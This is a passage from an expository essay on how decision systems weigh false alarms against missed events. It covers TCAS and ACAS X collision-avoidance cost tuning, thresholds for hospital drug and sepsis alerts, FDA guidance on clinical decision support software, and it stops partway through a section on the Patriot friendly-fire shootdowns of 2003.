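The best-documented change from rules to stated costs took place in aviation. After a mid-air collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978 and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986, the US Congress required airliners to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide now have to carry it. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how the current form, TCAS II, decides what to tell the pilots:

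1. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines to estimate the time until they are closest and how far apart they will then be. If both figures are small, it issues an alert.
2. It works out where a standard climb and a standard descent would take the aircraft, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation.
3. It picks the lowest rate of climb or descent that still gives the required separation.

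Many more rules allow for sensor errors and pilots' varying responses, and determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an alert.

The balance between missed warnings and needless ones depends on what counts as "small" in step 1. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) plots the result for two aircraft flying level toward each other at about 8,000 feet. About 26 seconds before they pass, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend if the vertical separation is less than 350 feet. Between 350 and 600 feet, it tells them only to limit their climb or descent. But US procedures allow 500 feet between an aircraft flying by instruments and one flying visually, so TCAS issues alerts to pilots who are following the procedures. Such encounters account for 51% of the alerts recorded around US airports, and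 more than 80% of alerts occur during normal operations.

An analyst can work backwards from the rule to the trade-off it implies, as with the fever rule in the clinic. Suppose that a pair of aircraft 500 feet apart has a 0.3% chance of a near mid-air collision without an alert and a 0.1% chance with one (invented figures). Issuing the alert is right only if a near mid-air collision is at least 500 times as bad as an alert. The people who wrote the TCAS rules might have accepted that ratio, but they wrote the rules as thresholds in feet and seconds, with no figure for how bad an alert is.

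The ratio also depends on traffic, which has changed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) quotes the laboratory's James Kuchar, who calls TCAS "extremely successful but also very rigid". He says it tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than in the 1980s. Because collisions are rare, designers can learn little from experience alone about how to set the balance. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate for jet transport aircraft at one mid-air collision in 100 million flight hours.

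Some pilots have made their own trade-off between unnecessary alerts and collision risk. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, reports that TCAS alerts so frequently on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switch off its instructions to climb or descend. They then get no such instruction if another aircraft strays into their path. A low alert threshold that seems cautious can therefore protect an aircraft less than a higher one that pilots would tolerate.

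Changing the rules in TCAS was slow. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and TCAS did not reverse its instruction to the second crew. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that a reversal would have prevented the collision. Engineers later added a rule for that situation. Holland and colleagues note that TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

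### ACAS X and its stated costs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), in 2009. Its engineers do not write rules for when to issue an alert. They write down how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad various events are, and a computer works out the best action for each situation. It starts from the moment when the aircraft are closest and works backwards one second at a time, using the formula

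J(s) = minimum over all actions a of [C(s, a) + sum over next situations s′ of P(s′, given s and a) × J(s′)]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s onward, and C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a. A situation consists of a few quantities, such as the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds and the time left. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the calculation may cover up to 10 million situations but takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. It produces a table of about 300 megabytes, which the aircraft's equipment reads every second.

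In a talk reported by Flight Safety Foundation (2014), Michael Castle, a systems engineer working for the FAA, gave the weights as 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.01 for an alert, with a reward of 0.0001 for being clear of conflict. An early prototype from 2011 used the same three values, plus 0.009 for strengthening an alert and 0.01 for reversing it. Its designers chose these figures somewhat arbitrarily. They gave strengthening a lower weight than reversing because the pilot has to manoeuvre less sharply. They applied the reward for every second without an alert so that the system would stop alerting once the danger had passed.

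With these costs, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near mid-air collision by at least one percentage point, ignoring any later costs. In the example of the aircraft 500 feet apart, an alert lowers the chance by only 0.2 points, so the system should not issue one.

A simplified encounter with invented probabilities shows how the costs affect timing. Another aircraft is approaching at nearly the same altitude, and the system can tell the pilot to climb now or wait five seconds. If it issues the alert now, there is an 80% chance that the climb will work, leaving a 0.1% chance of a near mid-air collision. There is a 20% chance that the other aircraft will climb too, in which case the system must reverse the alert, leaving a 0.5% chance. If it waits, there is a 60% chance that the aircraft will drift apart and need no alert. Otherwise, it must issue a late alert, leaving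 a 3% chance. The expected costs are:

- alert now: 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.0138
- wait: 0.4 × (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.016

The system therefore issues the alert now. If the engineers doubled the cost of an alert to 0.02, the totals would be 0.0238 for alerting now and 0.020 for waiting, so the system would wait. The two calculations show that this change would reduce needless alerts but raise the chance of a near mid-air collision in this encounter from 0.18% to 1.2%.

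ACAS X delays some alerts when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, to see which will end up higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues say this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because the older system has no such delay.

### How the engineers tuned the costs

Castle spoke of playing with the relative weights until the system behaved as desired. The engineers did not set them by asking anyone how bad a collision is, and the published weights would be a strange statement of values if taken literally. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and many such encounters cause no damage. If one in ten ended in a collision, the weights would make a collision only as bad as 1,000 alerts, which few passengers would accept.

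Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of this work over fifteen months. In each round, the team recalculated the table, simulated many encounters with both ACAS X and TCAS, listed the problems, and then changed or added costs. The first version of ACAS X was safer than TCAS but had nearly five times as many reversals, which can confuse pilots. In one encounter, it reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The first three versions also issued fewer alerts in total but more of the disruptive kind that tell a pilot to climb or descend.

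To reduce disruption, the team raised the cost of alerts in general and added a cost that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the one the system advises. They also raised the cost of a reversal and gave any further reversal in the same encounter an infinite cost. The calculation therefore treats a second reversal as worse than a certain collision, although nobody believes it is. The infinite cost was meant to stop the system from giving pilots a series of contradictory instructions, and it does so reliably because it amounts to a ban. But like an old-style rule, the ban excludes an option without calculating the effect on safety. Below a certain altitude, a separate rule outside the table prevents ACAS X from telling pilots to climb or descend, whatever the expected costs.

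The team's targets show its priorities more clearly than its weights do. Safety came first, and ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. TCAS's balance between safety and disruption, which its writers had never stated as a ratio, therefore became the minimum standard for ACAS X. The engineers used pilots' views to decide which kinds of alert to discourage, but adjusted the costs based on the results. They could instead have asked pilots, passengers and airlines how many needless alerts they would accept to prevent one collision.

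Adjusting costs is still considerably better than editing rules. When the team found too many reversals, it could raise one cost and recalculate every decision consistently, and it completed nine versions in less time than one small revision of TCAS had taken. Because the costs were stated, a critic could also ask what would happen if the cost assigned to an alert were halved.

### The simulated results

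The final version in the study by Holland and colleagues differed from TCAS as follows.

| Measure | Change compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near mid-air collision | −59% |
| All alerts | −59% |
| Disruptive alerts | −28% |
| Reversals | −65% |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | −53% |
| Strengthened alerts | +6% |

For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would occur without any system, about 36 would occur with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X, including those the systems themselves cause. These estimates come from millions of simulated encounters based on nine months of US radar data. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the reductions in alerts (59% in the abstract, 50% in the discussion) and reversals (65% in one place, 68% in another).

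Strengthened alerts became more common because ACAS X starts with the gentlest instruction that should be safe and strengthens it if the aircraft keep converging. The team had aimed to match TCAS on every measure but accepted a worse result on this one to get better results on others.

The comparison of alert rates probably favours ACAS X. It used replays of more than 100,000 real encounters, and Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that TCAS had issued an alert in each one. The recordings therefore include every needless TCAS alert that ACAS X would avoid, but omit any encounter in which only ACAS X would have issued an alert. The researchers also tuned the costs on these recordings, so the system may do somewhat worse on new traffic. The estimates of collision risk aren't affected by how the encounters were selected, because they come from a separate model of the airspace.

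Results also depended on what the model included. In the 2012 study, an earlier version of ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall but 38% more on approaches to parallel runways, because the engineers had not included such approaches in the model. Aircraft on parallel approaches fly close together on purpose, but the program treated them like any others on converging paths. No choice of costs would have enabled the program to distinguish the two cases. The engineers began work on a variant with a separate table for parallel approaches.

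By 2014, after a twelfth round of simulations, Castle reported that the risk of a near mid-air collision was about 40% to 60% of the risk with TCAS, and that alerts were 30% to 40% less frequent. The safety gain was similar to the earlier result, but the reduction in alerts was smaller. This version also used satellite position reports from other aircraft, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

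### Adoption by 2026

Standards bodies in the United States and Europe finished the requirements for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in September 2018. Europe opened its airspace to it in March 2025. FlightGlobal describes this as the first major change in Europe's rules on such equipment since TCAS version 7.1 became compulsory in 2015. As amended, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) allows either system, so airlines can keep the one they have.

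It is less clear how many airliners use ACAS Xa. The FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022, but slides it had online in May 2025 list no applications or certifications for ACAS Xa equipment under its 2020 standard. However, a 2026 article on the website of the International Federation of Airworthiness describes the system as already in the field and replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft. Manufacturers may have obtained approval in between, but the system is unlikely to have spread far in so short a time. The gains therefore remain simulation results rather than measurements from service.

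In March 2026 the European standards body EUROCAE asked for comments on a draft standard for ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for helicopters. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) describes ACAS Xa as the future successor of TCAS II.

In February 2026, US Representative Samuel Graves introduced a bill that would require more aircraft to carry collision avoidance equipment. According to the summary in Congress.wiki's *To require certain aircraft to be equipped and operating with collision prevention* (2026), airlines, helicopter operators and owners of small aircraft could face substantial costs. Such a requirement also sets an exchange rate, this time between money and lives. If 100,000 owners each had to spend $20,000 (invented figures), the total would be $2 billion. At Nathwani's $20 per micromort, or $20 million per death prevented, the equipment would have to prevent at least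 100 deaths to be worth its price.

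## Hospital alerts and the choice of a threshold, 1990 to 2026

Designers of hospital software, like those of collision avoidance systems, have to decide when a warning is worth an interruption. By the mid-1990s, a medical record system at the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana had been sending doctors reminders for more than 20 years. Its if-then rules, written in a language called CARE, checked a patient's electronic record and displayed a message, such as a suggestion to start a drug, when the conditions matched. Wagner, Overhage and colleagues report in *Representing CARE Rules in a Decision-theoretic Formalism* (1996) that such reminders strongly influenced doctors and improved some outcomes. The main unsolved problem was how to reduce false alarms, meaning reminders to do something inappropriate for the patient, without losing true alarms.

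### The four outcomes of a reminder

One rule of thumb that rule writers of the time passed on was not to write a rule if more than 66% of its alarms would be false. This action threshold of 34% implies that a true alarm does about 1.9 times as much good as a false one does harm. The limit was the same for every reminder. If a warning about a fatal allergy did 100 times as much good when true as harm when false, it would be worth sending even if 99% of the warnings were false.

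Wagner and colleagues wanted the program to calculate whether each reminder was worth sending. They distinguish four outcomes, because a reminder can be appropriate or not and the doctor can follow it or not. The utility of each outcome is the value of what the doctor then does, minus the burden of the interruption. Sending nothing has a utility of zero. They estimate from published studies that doctors ignore 30% of true alarms. The other figures in this example are invented.

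| Outcome of 100 reminders | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate, doctor follows it | 28 | +10 | +280 |
| Appropriate, doctor ignores it | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Inappropriate, doctor follows it | 6 | −20 | −120 |
| Inappropriate, doctor ignores it | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of interruptions | 100 | −1 | −100 |

The total is +60, so the program should send the reminder. If doctors followed 10 of the inappropriate reminders instead of 6, the total would be −20 and the program should not send it. In both cases 60% of the alarms are false, so the rule of thumb would allow the reminder. Wagner and colleagues knew of no published data on how often doctors follow false alarms.

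Wagner and colleagues tested whether this method could represent real rules by examining 21 CARE rules on problems of old age. The rules contained 184 reminders, 69 of them in a single rule. Each rule goes through a list of cases in order, sends the reminder for the first case that matches, and stops. In a rule for uncontrolled high blood pressure, all the reminders to raise the dose of ACE inhibitors come before those for calcium-channel blockers, which come before those for beta-blockers. They explain that this order reflects the rule writer's preference, based on the medical literature. In their version, a utility function represents this preference, and the order of the cases no longer matters.

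The two versions can give different advice when the records are unreliable. Suppose an appropriate reminder is worth 10 for an ACE inhibitor and 8 for a calcium-channel blocker, and an inappropriate one is worth nothing. If gaps in the record leave a 60% chance that the first is appropriate and a 90% chance that the second is, their expected values are 6 and 7.2, but the CARE rule would still send the ACE inhibitor reminder.

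Wagner and colleagues found that they could translate all 21 rules, but they had not yet obtained the probabilities and utilities or built the program. Their paper therefore shows that decision theory can express what the rules do, but not whether it would do better. The new version would behave exactly like the old one if the records had no errors and the utilities matched the order of the cases.

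### What an override means

Similar rules spread with electronic records, and many now warn doctors about drugs as they prescribe them. Doctors override such an alert when they dismiss it and continue with the order. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, reports that override rates for medication alerts in general can exceed 90%. But it also cites evidence that decision support can reduce medication errors in hospitals by up to 81%.

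Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If these reasons were sincere, the alert affected the patient's care in about 60% of overrides, but doctors may have picked whichever reason closed the alert.

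Reviewers can also judge alerts afterwards. The 2025 review describes an academic medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers classed 92% as clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. The reviewers' verdict also depends on a threshold, because someone had to decide how likely or how serious a harm must be to count as significant. Even when only 8% of alerts are significant, sending them all is worthwhile if a significant alert does at least 11.5 times as much good as an insignificant one does harm.

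Alerts with narrower conditions can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about certain painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency departments and 57% in rheumatology. It was 60% for patients who had taken these painkillers before and, by subtraction, 4% for the rest.

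Doctors may have taken a patient's earlier use of the painkillers as evidence that the drugs were safe for that patient. But patients who have used them for years may also have more pain and be willing to accept more risk. As with the fever rule, the decision alone does not show whether the doctor disagreed with the alert about a probability or a value.

Some false alarms occur because a rule interrupts the wrong person, and changing a threshold would not prevent them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asks doctors to verify a patient's home medications if they open that part of the record before the pharmacist has finished with it.

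### When useful rules do harm together

The 2025 review cites research by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, who found that the more alerts doctors receive per patient, the less attention they pay to each one. A hospital can therefore do harm by adding rules that would each be useful alone, because the extra alerts can make doctors more likely to ignore the others.

Suppose an allergy rule sends a doctor 10 alerts a day, worth an average of 10 each if the doctor follows them. Four minor rules each send 10 alerts a day too, worth an average of 2 each if followed. Every alert takes up time worth 0.5, and each additional alert per day lowers the share the doctor follows by one percentage point.

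| Active rules | Alerts a day | Share followed | Net value a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy rule only | 10 | 90% | 85 |
| Allergy rule and one minor rule | 20 | 80% | 86 |
| Allergy rule and two minor rules | 30 | 70% | 83 |
| Allergy rule and four minor rules | 50 | 50% | 65 |

On its own, a minor rule has a net value of 10 × 2 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.5 = 13. A committee that checked the rules one at a time would approve all four, but the hospital would then be worse off than with the allergy rule alone. The doctor would follow 5 allergy warnings a day instead of 9.

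The committee mistakenly counts only the 0.5 in lost time. When only the allergy rule is active, one more alert also lowers the value of the existing alerts by 1% of 100, so the total loss is 1.5. That loss grows as the hospital adds rules, and once one minor rule is active, a second is no longer worthwhile. Wagner and colleagues noted that developers sometimes switched off rules only to reduce the number of reminders. Their model let a rule writer represent conflicts between particular reminders but treated all others as independent, so it would also have omitted the loss in value of existing alerts. They expected that decision theory could eventually model the effect of sending too many reminders at once.

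### A predicted risk and a cut-off

In many newer alert systems, a statistical model trained on data from past patients replaces most of the handwritten conditions. The model calculates a score, and the one remaining rule sends an alert if the score reaches a cut-off. One widely used example is for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can quickly become fatal. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

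In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested that first version on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, which they called substantially worse than the developer had reported. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, the alerts identified 33% of patients with sepsis, and 12% of alerts were correct. At those rates, in 1,000 hospitalizations the alerts would identify about 23 patients with sepsis, miss 47 and raise 170 false alarms.

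One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of when sepsis begins but wasn't wrong. He considered that definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

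An AUC doesn't specify a cut-off, so it can't show whether a hospital should turn the alerts on. That decision depends on how the benefit of a true alert compares with the harm of a false one.

### Net benefit

Suppose a hospital has n patients, and its alerts identify TP of them correctly (true positives) and FP wrongly (false positives). If a true alert has a benefit B and a false one a harm C, the alerts change total utility, compared with sending none, by

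TP × B − FP × C

Dividing by n and by B gives the average per patient, with one true alert as the unit:

TP/n − (FP/n) × C/B

From the action threshold p* = C/(B + C), it follows that C/B = p*/(1 − p*), so

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

A decision curve plots net benefit for a range of thresholds, so hospitals with different values can each read off their own result.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second Epic model on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, without showing doctors the scores. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of these hospitalizations. At a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommended for initial testing, the model identified 650 of the 1,049 and would have caused false alerts in about 3,830 other hospitalizations. The table gives a worked example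 of net benefit per 1,000 hospitalizations, based on these figures.

| Action threshold p* | False alerts that cancel out one true alert | Net benefit of alerts at a score of 25 | Net benefit of an alert for every patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 19.1 | 23.1 |
| 2% | 49 | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| 5% | 19 | 14.0 | −18.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.0 | −74.6 |
| 20% | 4 | −9.6 | −209.0 |

At a threshold of 10%, the alerts are worth as much as identifying 7 patients with sepsis per 1,000 with no false alarms. At 20%, the hospital would do better to leave them off. At 1%, it would do better to have staff check every patient, because the model misses too many cases. The same alerts can therefore be useful in one hospital and harmful in another that has identical patients but a different threshold. This table keeps the score cut-off at 25, whereas a full decision curve would adjust it to match each threshold.

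A single cut-off also works differently for patients of different ages. In the Boston data, the alerts identified 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of other patients that age. In patients over 69, they identified 67% of cases and falsely flagged 32% of the others. A single cut-off might be the right policy if an alert did the same good and harm at every age. But a hospital that gave extra weight to the years of life a young patient stands to lose would use a lower cut-off for the young.

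### What counts as one alert

The net benefit table counts each hospitalization once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated predictions hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The alerts are worth having if p* is below 14.5% when each hospitalization is counted once, but only if it is below about 4% when predictions are evaluated hourly. A hospital with a threshold of 10% would therefore use the alerts based on the first analysis but not the second.

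Tuttle and colleagues explain that the first count is too optimistic because it uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, but the highest score of the whole stay for patients who don't. The second count is closer to what a doctor experiences, but its results depend on the chosen time window. It also overstates the harm if it treats a repeated alert as a full false alarm when a doctor needs only a second to dismiss it.

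Hospitals can reduce repeated alerts by muting them for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their 2026 study, in which an eight-hour pause substantially reduced the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can suppress a later alert when the patient is about to develop sepsis. A hospital that uses a fixed pause is assuming that nothing learned in those hours could justify another interruption.

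### Choosing the cut-off

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, point out that a score of 60 from the model they tested did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. A hospital that wants to act when the risk reaches 10% therefore has to find out from its own records which score corresponds to that risk.

A hospital cannot safely copy its threshold from another hospital. To compare the four health systems, Wong and colleagues set each one's threshold so that the alerts would identify 60% of patients with sepsis. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, partly because each system had adjusted the model to its own patients. The proportion of alerts that were correct ranged from 13% to 26%. At 13%, the alerts are justified only if a correct alert does at least 6.7 times as much good as a false one does harm. At 26%, it needs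 to do only 2.8 times as much. If every hospital had to find the same proportion of sepsis cases, they would therefore have to make different trade-offs.

Researchers often choose a cut-off by a statistical rule, which may appear to avoid the question of values. One of the cut-offs that Dutta and colleagues report is the "Youden" point, where the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity is best. (Sensitivity is the proportion of sick patients whom the alerts identify, and specificity is the proportion of other patients whom they leave alone.) In its usual form, this method maximizes the sum of the two. If a proportion π of patients have the disease, that is the same as maximizing

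TP/n − (FP/n) × π/(1 − π)

This is the formula for net benefit with p* equal to π. The method therefore assumes that the threshold for acting equals the frequency of the disease. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 2.9% of 198,494 encounters involved sepsis under the definition most common in research, so one true alert would have to be worth 33 false ones. The cut-off was a score of 9, at which the alerts identified 82% of cases and 11% of alerts were correct. Under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis, so one true alert would have to be worth 83 false ones. This change in the ratio comes entirely from the definition and doesn't require anyone to change their view of sepsis or false alarms.

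The benefit of an alert also depends on what the doctor already knows. An accurate alert adds nothing if the doctor has just ordered antibiotics for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common early step in investigating sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in the four health systems, where AUCs fell by a few hundredths when they counted only the time before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

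Some patients with sepsis don't get a usable score in time. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met its definition during that hour without a blood count. By default, there is no alert for these patients, whatever cut-off the hospital has chosen.

### Evidence on patients

To set a threshold, a hospital needs to know how much patients gain from a true alert, but few studies have measured this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured how alerts affected care, rather than accuracy alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, describes two randomized trials. In one, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received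 standard care, with or without an alert for staff and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The alert and message reduced the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours and increased the median number of days that patients were alive and out of hospital from 22.5 to 24.1 out of 28. In the other trial, at a Thai hospital, an alert reduced the median time to antibiotics only from 50 to 46 minutes.

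The evidence for larger effects is weaker. When doctors responded within three hours to an alert from TREWS, another sepsis warning system, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. But doctors may respond fastest to the patients whose sepsis is easiest to recognize and treat, so the alerts may not have caused the whole difference.

As a rough illustration, suppose each true alert gave a patient 1.6 more days alive and out of hospital, as the medians in the first trial suggest. With six false alerts for each true one, the alerts would be worthwhile if each false alert did less harm than losing about six and a half hours of a patient's time out of hospital. That harm would include side effects from needless antibiotics and the time staff spend checking patients without sepsis. It cannot be estimated from the two trials, because their results cover only patients who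 had sepsis.

### Finding the threshold of a language model

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can recommend treatment without any score or cut-off that a hospital could inspect. Researchers can still infer a threshold from its answers. They could describe a patient with a 2% chance of infection, ask whether to give antibiotics, then raise the probability until the recommendation changes. The question has to state the probability because a recommendation to treat could otherwise reflect either a high estimate of the chance of infection or a judgment that missing an infection is much worse than giving unnecessary antibiotics.

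Suppose the model starts recommending antibiotics at a probability of 10% when the question is neutral, but at 25% when it is told to answer as a pharmacist concerned about drug resistance (both figures are invented). The implied harm of needless treatment, relative to the benefit of needed treatment, triples from 0.11 to 0.33, although the facts about the patient are the same. That might be reasonable, because a pharmacist may properly care more about future patients. But if changing "10 in 100 patients" to "10%" moved the threshold as much, no view about patients could justify it. The researchers would also have to ask each question many times, since a model can answer the same question differently. If it recommended antibiotics 60% of the time at one probability and 40% at a higher one, no single threshold would explain its advice.

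### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains which software a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, one of which is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. For this criterion, the guidance recommends that developers provide:

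- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is meant for;
- the information it needs about a patient, and how to obtain it;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data.

These recommendations are not binding, and they do not specifically cover an alert's cut-off or how the developers weighed missed cases against false alarms. A developer might mention a cut-off when describing the algorithm's logic, but could follow all four recommendations without stating how many false alarms it considered acceptable. The closest the guidance comes to covering values is an example of software that ranks cancer drugs, in which the developer explains the basis of the ranking. If the developer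 explained that the software ranks drugs by survival, a doctor would know that survival counts, but not how many weeks of it would outweigh severe nausea.

Drug-interaction warnings and reminders about preventive care can qualify for the exemption. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm does not, so it counts as a device and is subject to FDA requirements that this guidance does not cover. The FDA reasons that in an emergency, professionals have too little time to review a recommendation and tend to rely on it too much. Such overreliance can occur alongside override rates of around 90%, because doctors can both follow false alarms and ignore true ones, in the terms Wagner and colleagues used.

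The guidance does not define exactly when a decision is too urgent for the exemption. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the 2022 version left the same uncertainty. The guidance's examples give some indication. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary medical information, but it does intend to enforce them for software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

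This tolerance for some risk predictions is a change from the 2022 version. A flow chart that the FDA published for that version listed risk scores and probabilities of disease among the outputs that make software a medical device, while lists of treatment options could be exempt. Developers who wanted to avoid regulation therefore had a reason to leave out the probability, which a doctor would need to apply a patient's own threshold.

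The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Under the 2026 guidance, software that makes recommendations directly to patients or caregivers is a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products. A modern version of RACHEL that advised infertile couples directly, based on their preferences, would therefore be a device, while a program that advised their doctor without asking about those preferences could be exempt.

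## Military decision aids after the Patriot shootdowns, 2003 to 2026

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. Like a sepsis alert, it has to classify what it detects from uncertain evidence, and its crew may have only a minute to respond. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three people aboard.

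### How a computer took a Tornado for a missile

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what went wrong:

1. As the aircraft began its descent, a Patriot battery that was watching for ballistic missiles tracked it. The flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.
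2. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft could answer.
3. A symbol on the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

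Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Like the definition of fever in the clinic program, these criteria look factual but imply a value judgment, because with broader criteria the system detects more unfamiliar missiles but also misclassifies more friendly aircraft as missiles.

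The board also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire, because its flight path was changing. Waiting could therefore have helped the crew identify the track, but it would have put the battery at greater risk if the missile was real. As an example with invented figures, suppose a short delay would reveal 80% of friendly aircraft but raise a real missile's chance of destroying the battery by 20 percentage points, and that losing the battery is twice as bad as losing the aircraft. The crew should wait if the chance that the track is friendly is above one third. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

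### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's record in the whole campaign. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, a ratio the board gives as 4,000 to 1. The board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but a poor match for these conditions.

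The table compares two sets of criteria in two wars. The broad criteria recognize 99% of missiles but misidentify one friendly flight in 10,000. The tight ones recognize 90% of missiles and misidentify one friendly flight in 100,000. These rates and the heavy attack are invented.

| | Heavy attack | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 4,100 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Missiles recognized, broad criteria | 4,059 | 8.9 |
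| Missiles recognized, tight criteria | 3,690 | 8.1 |
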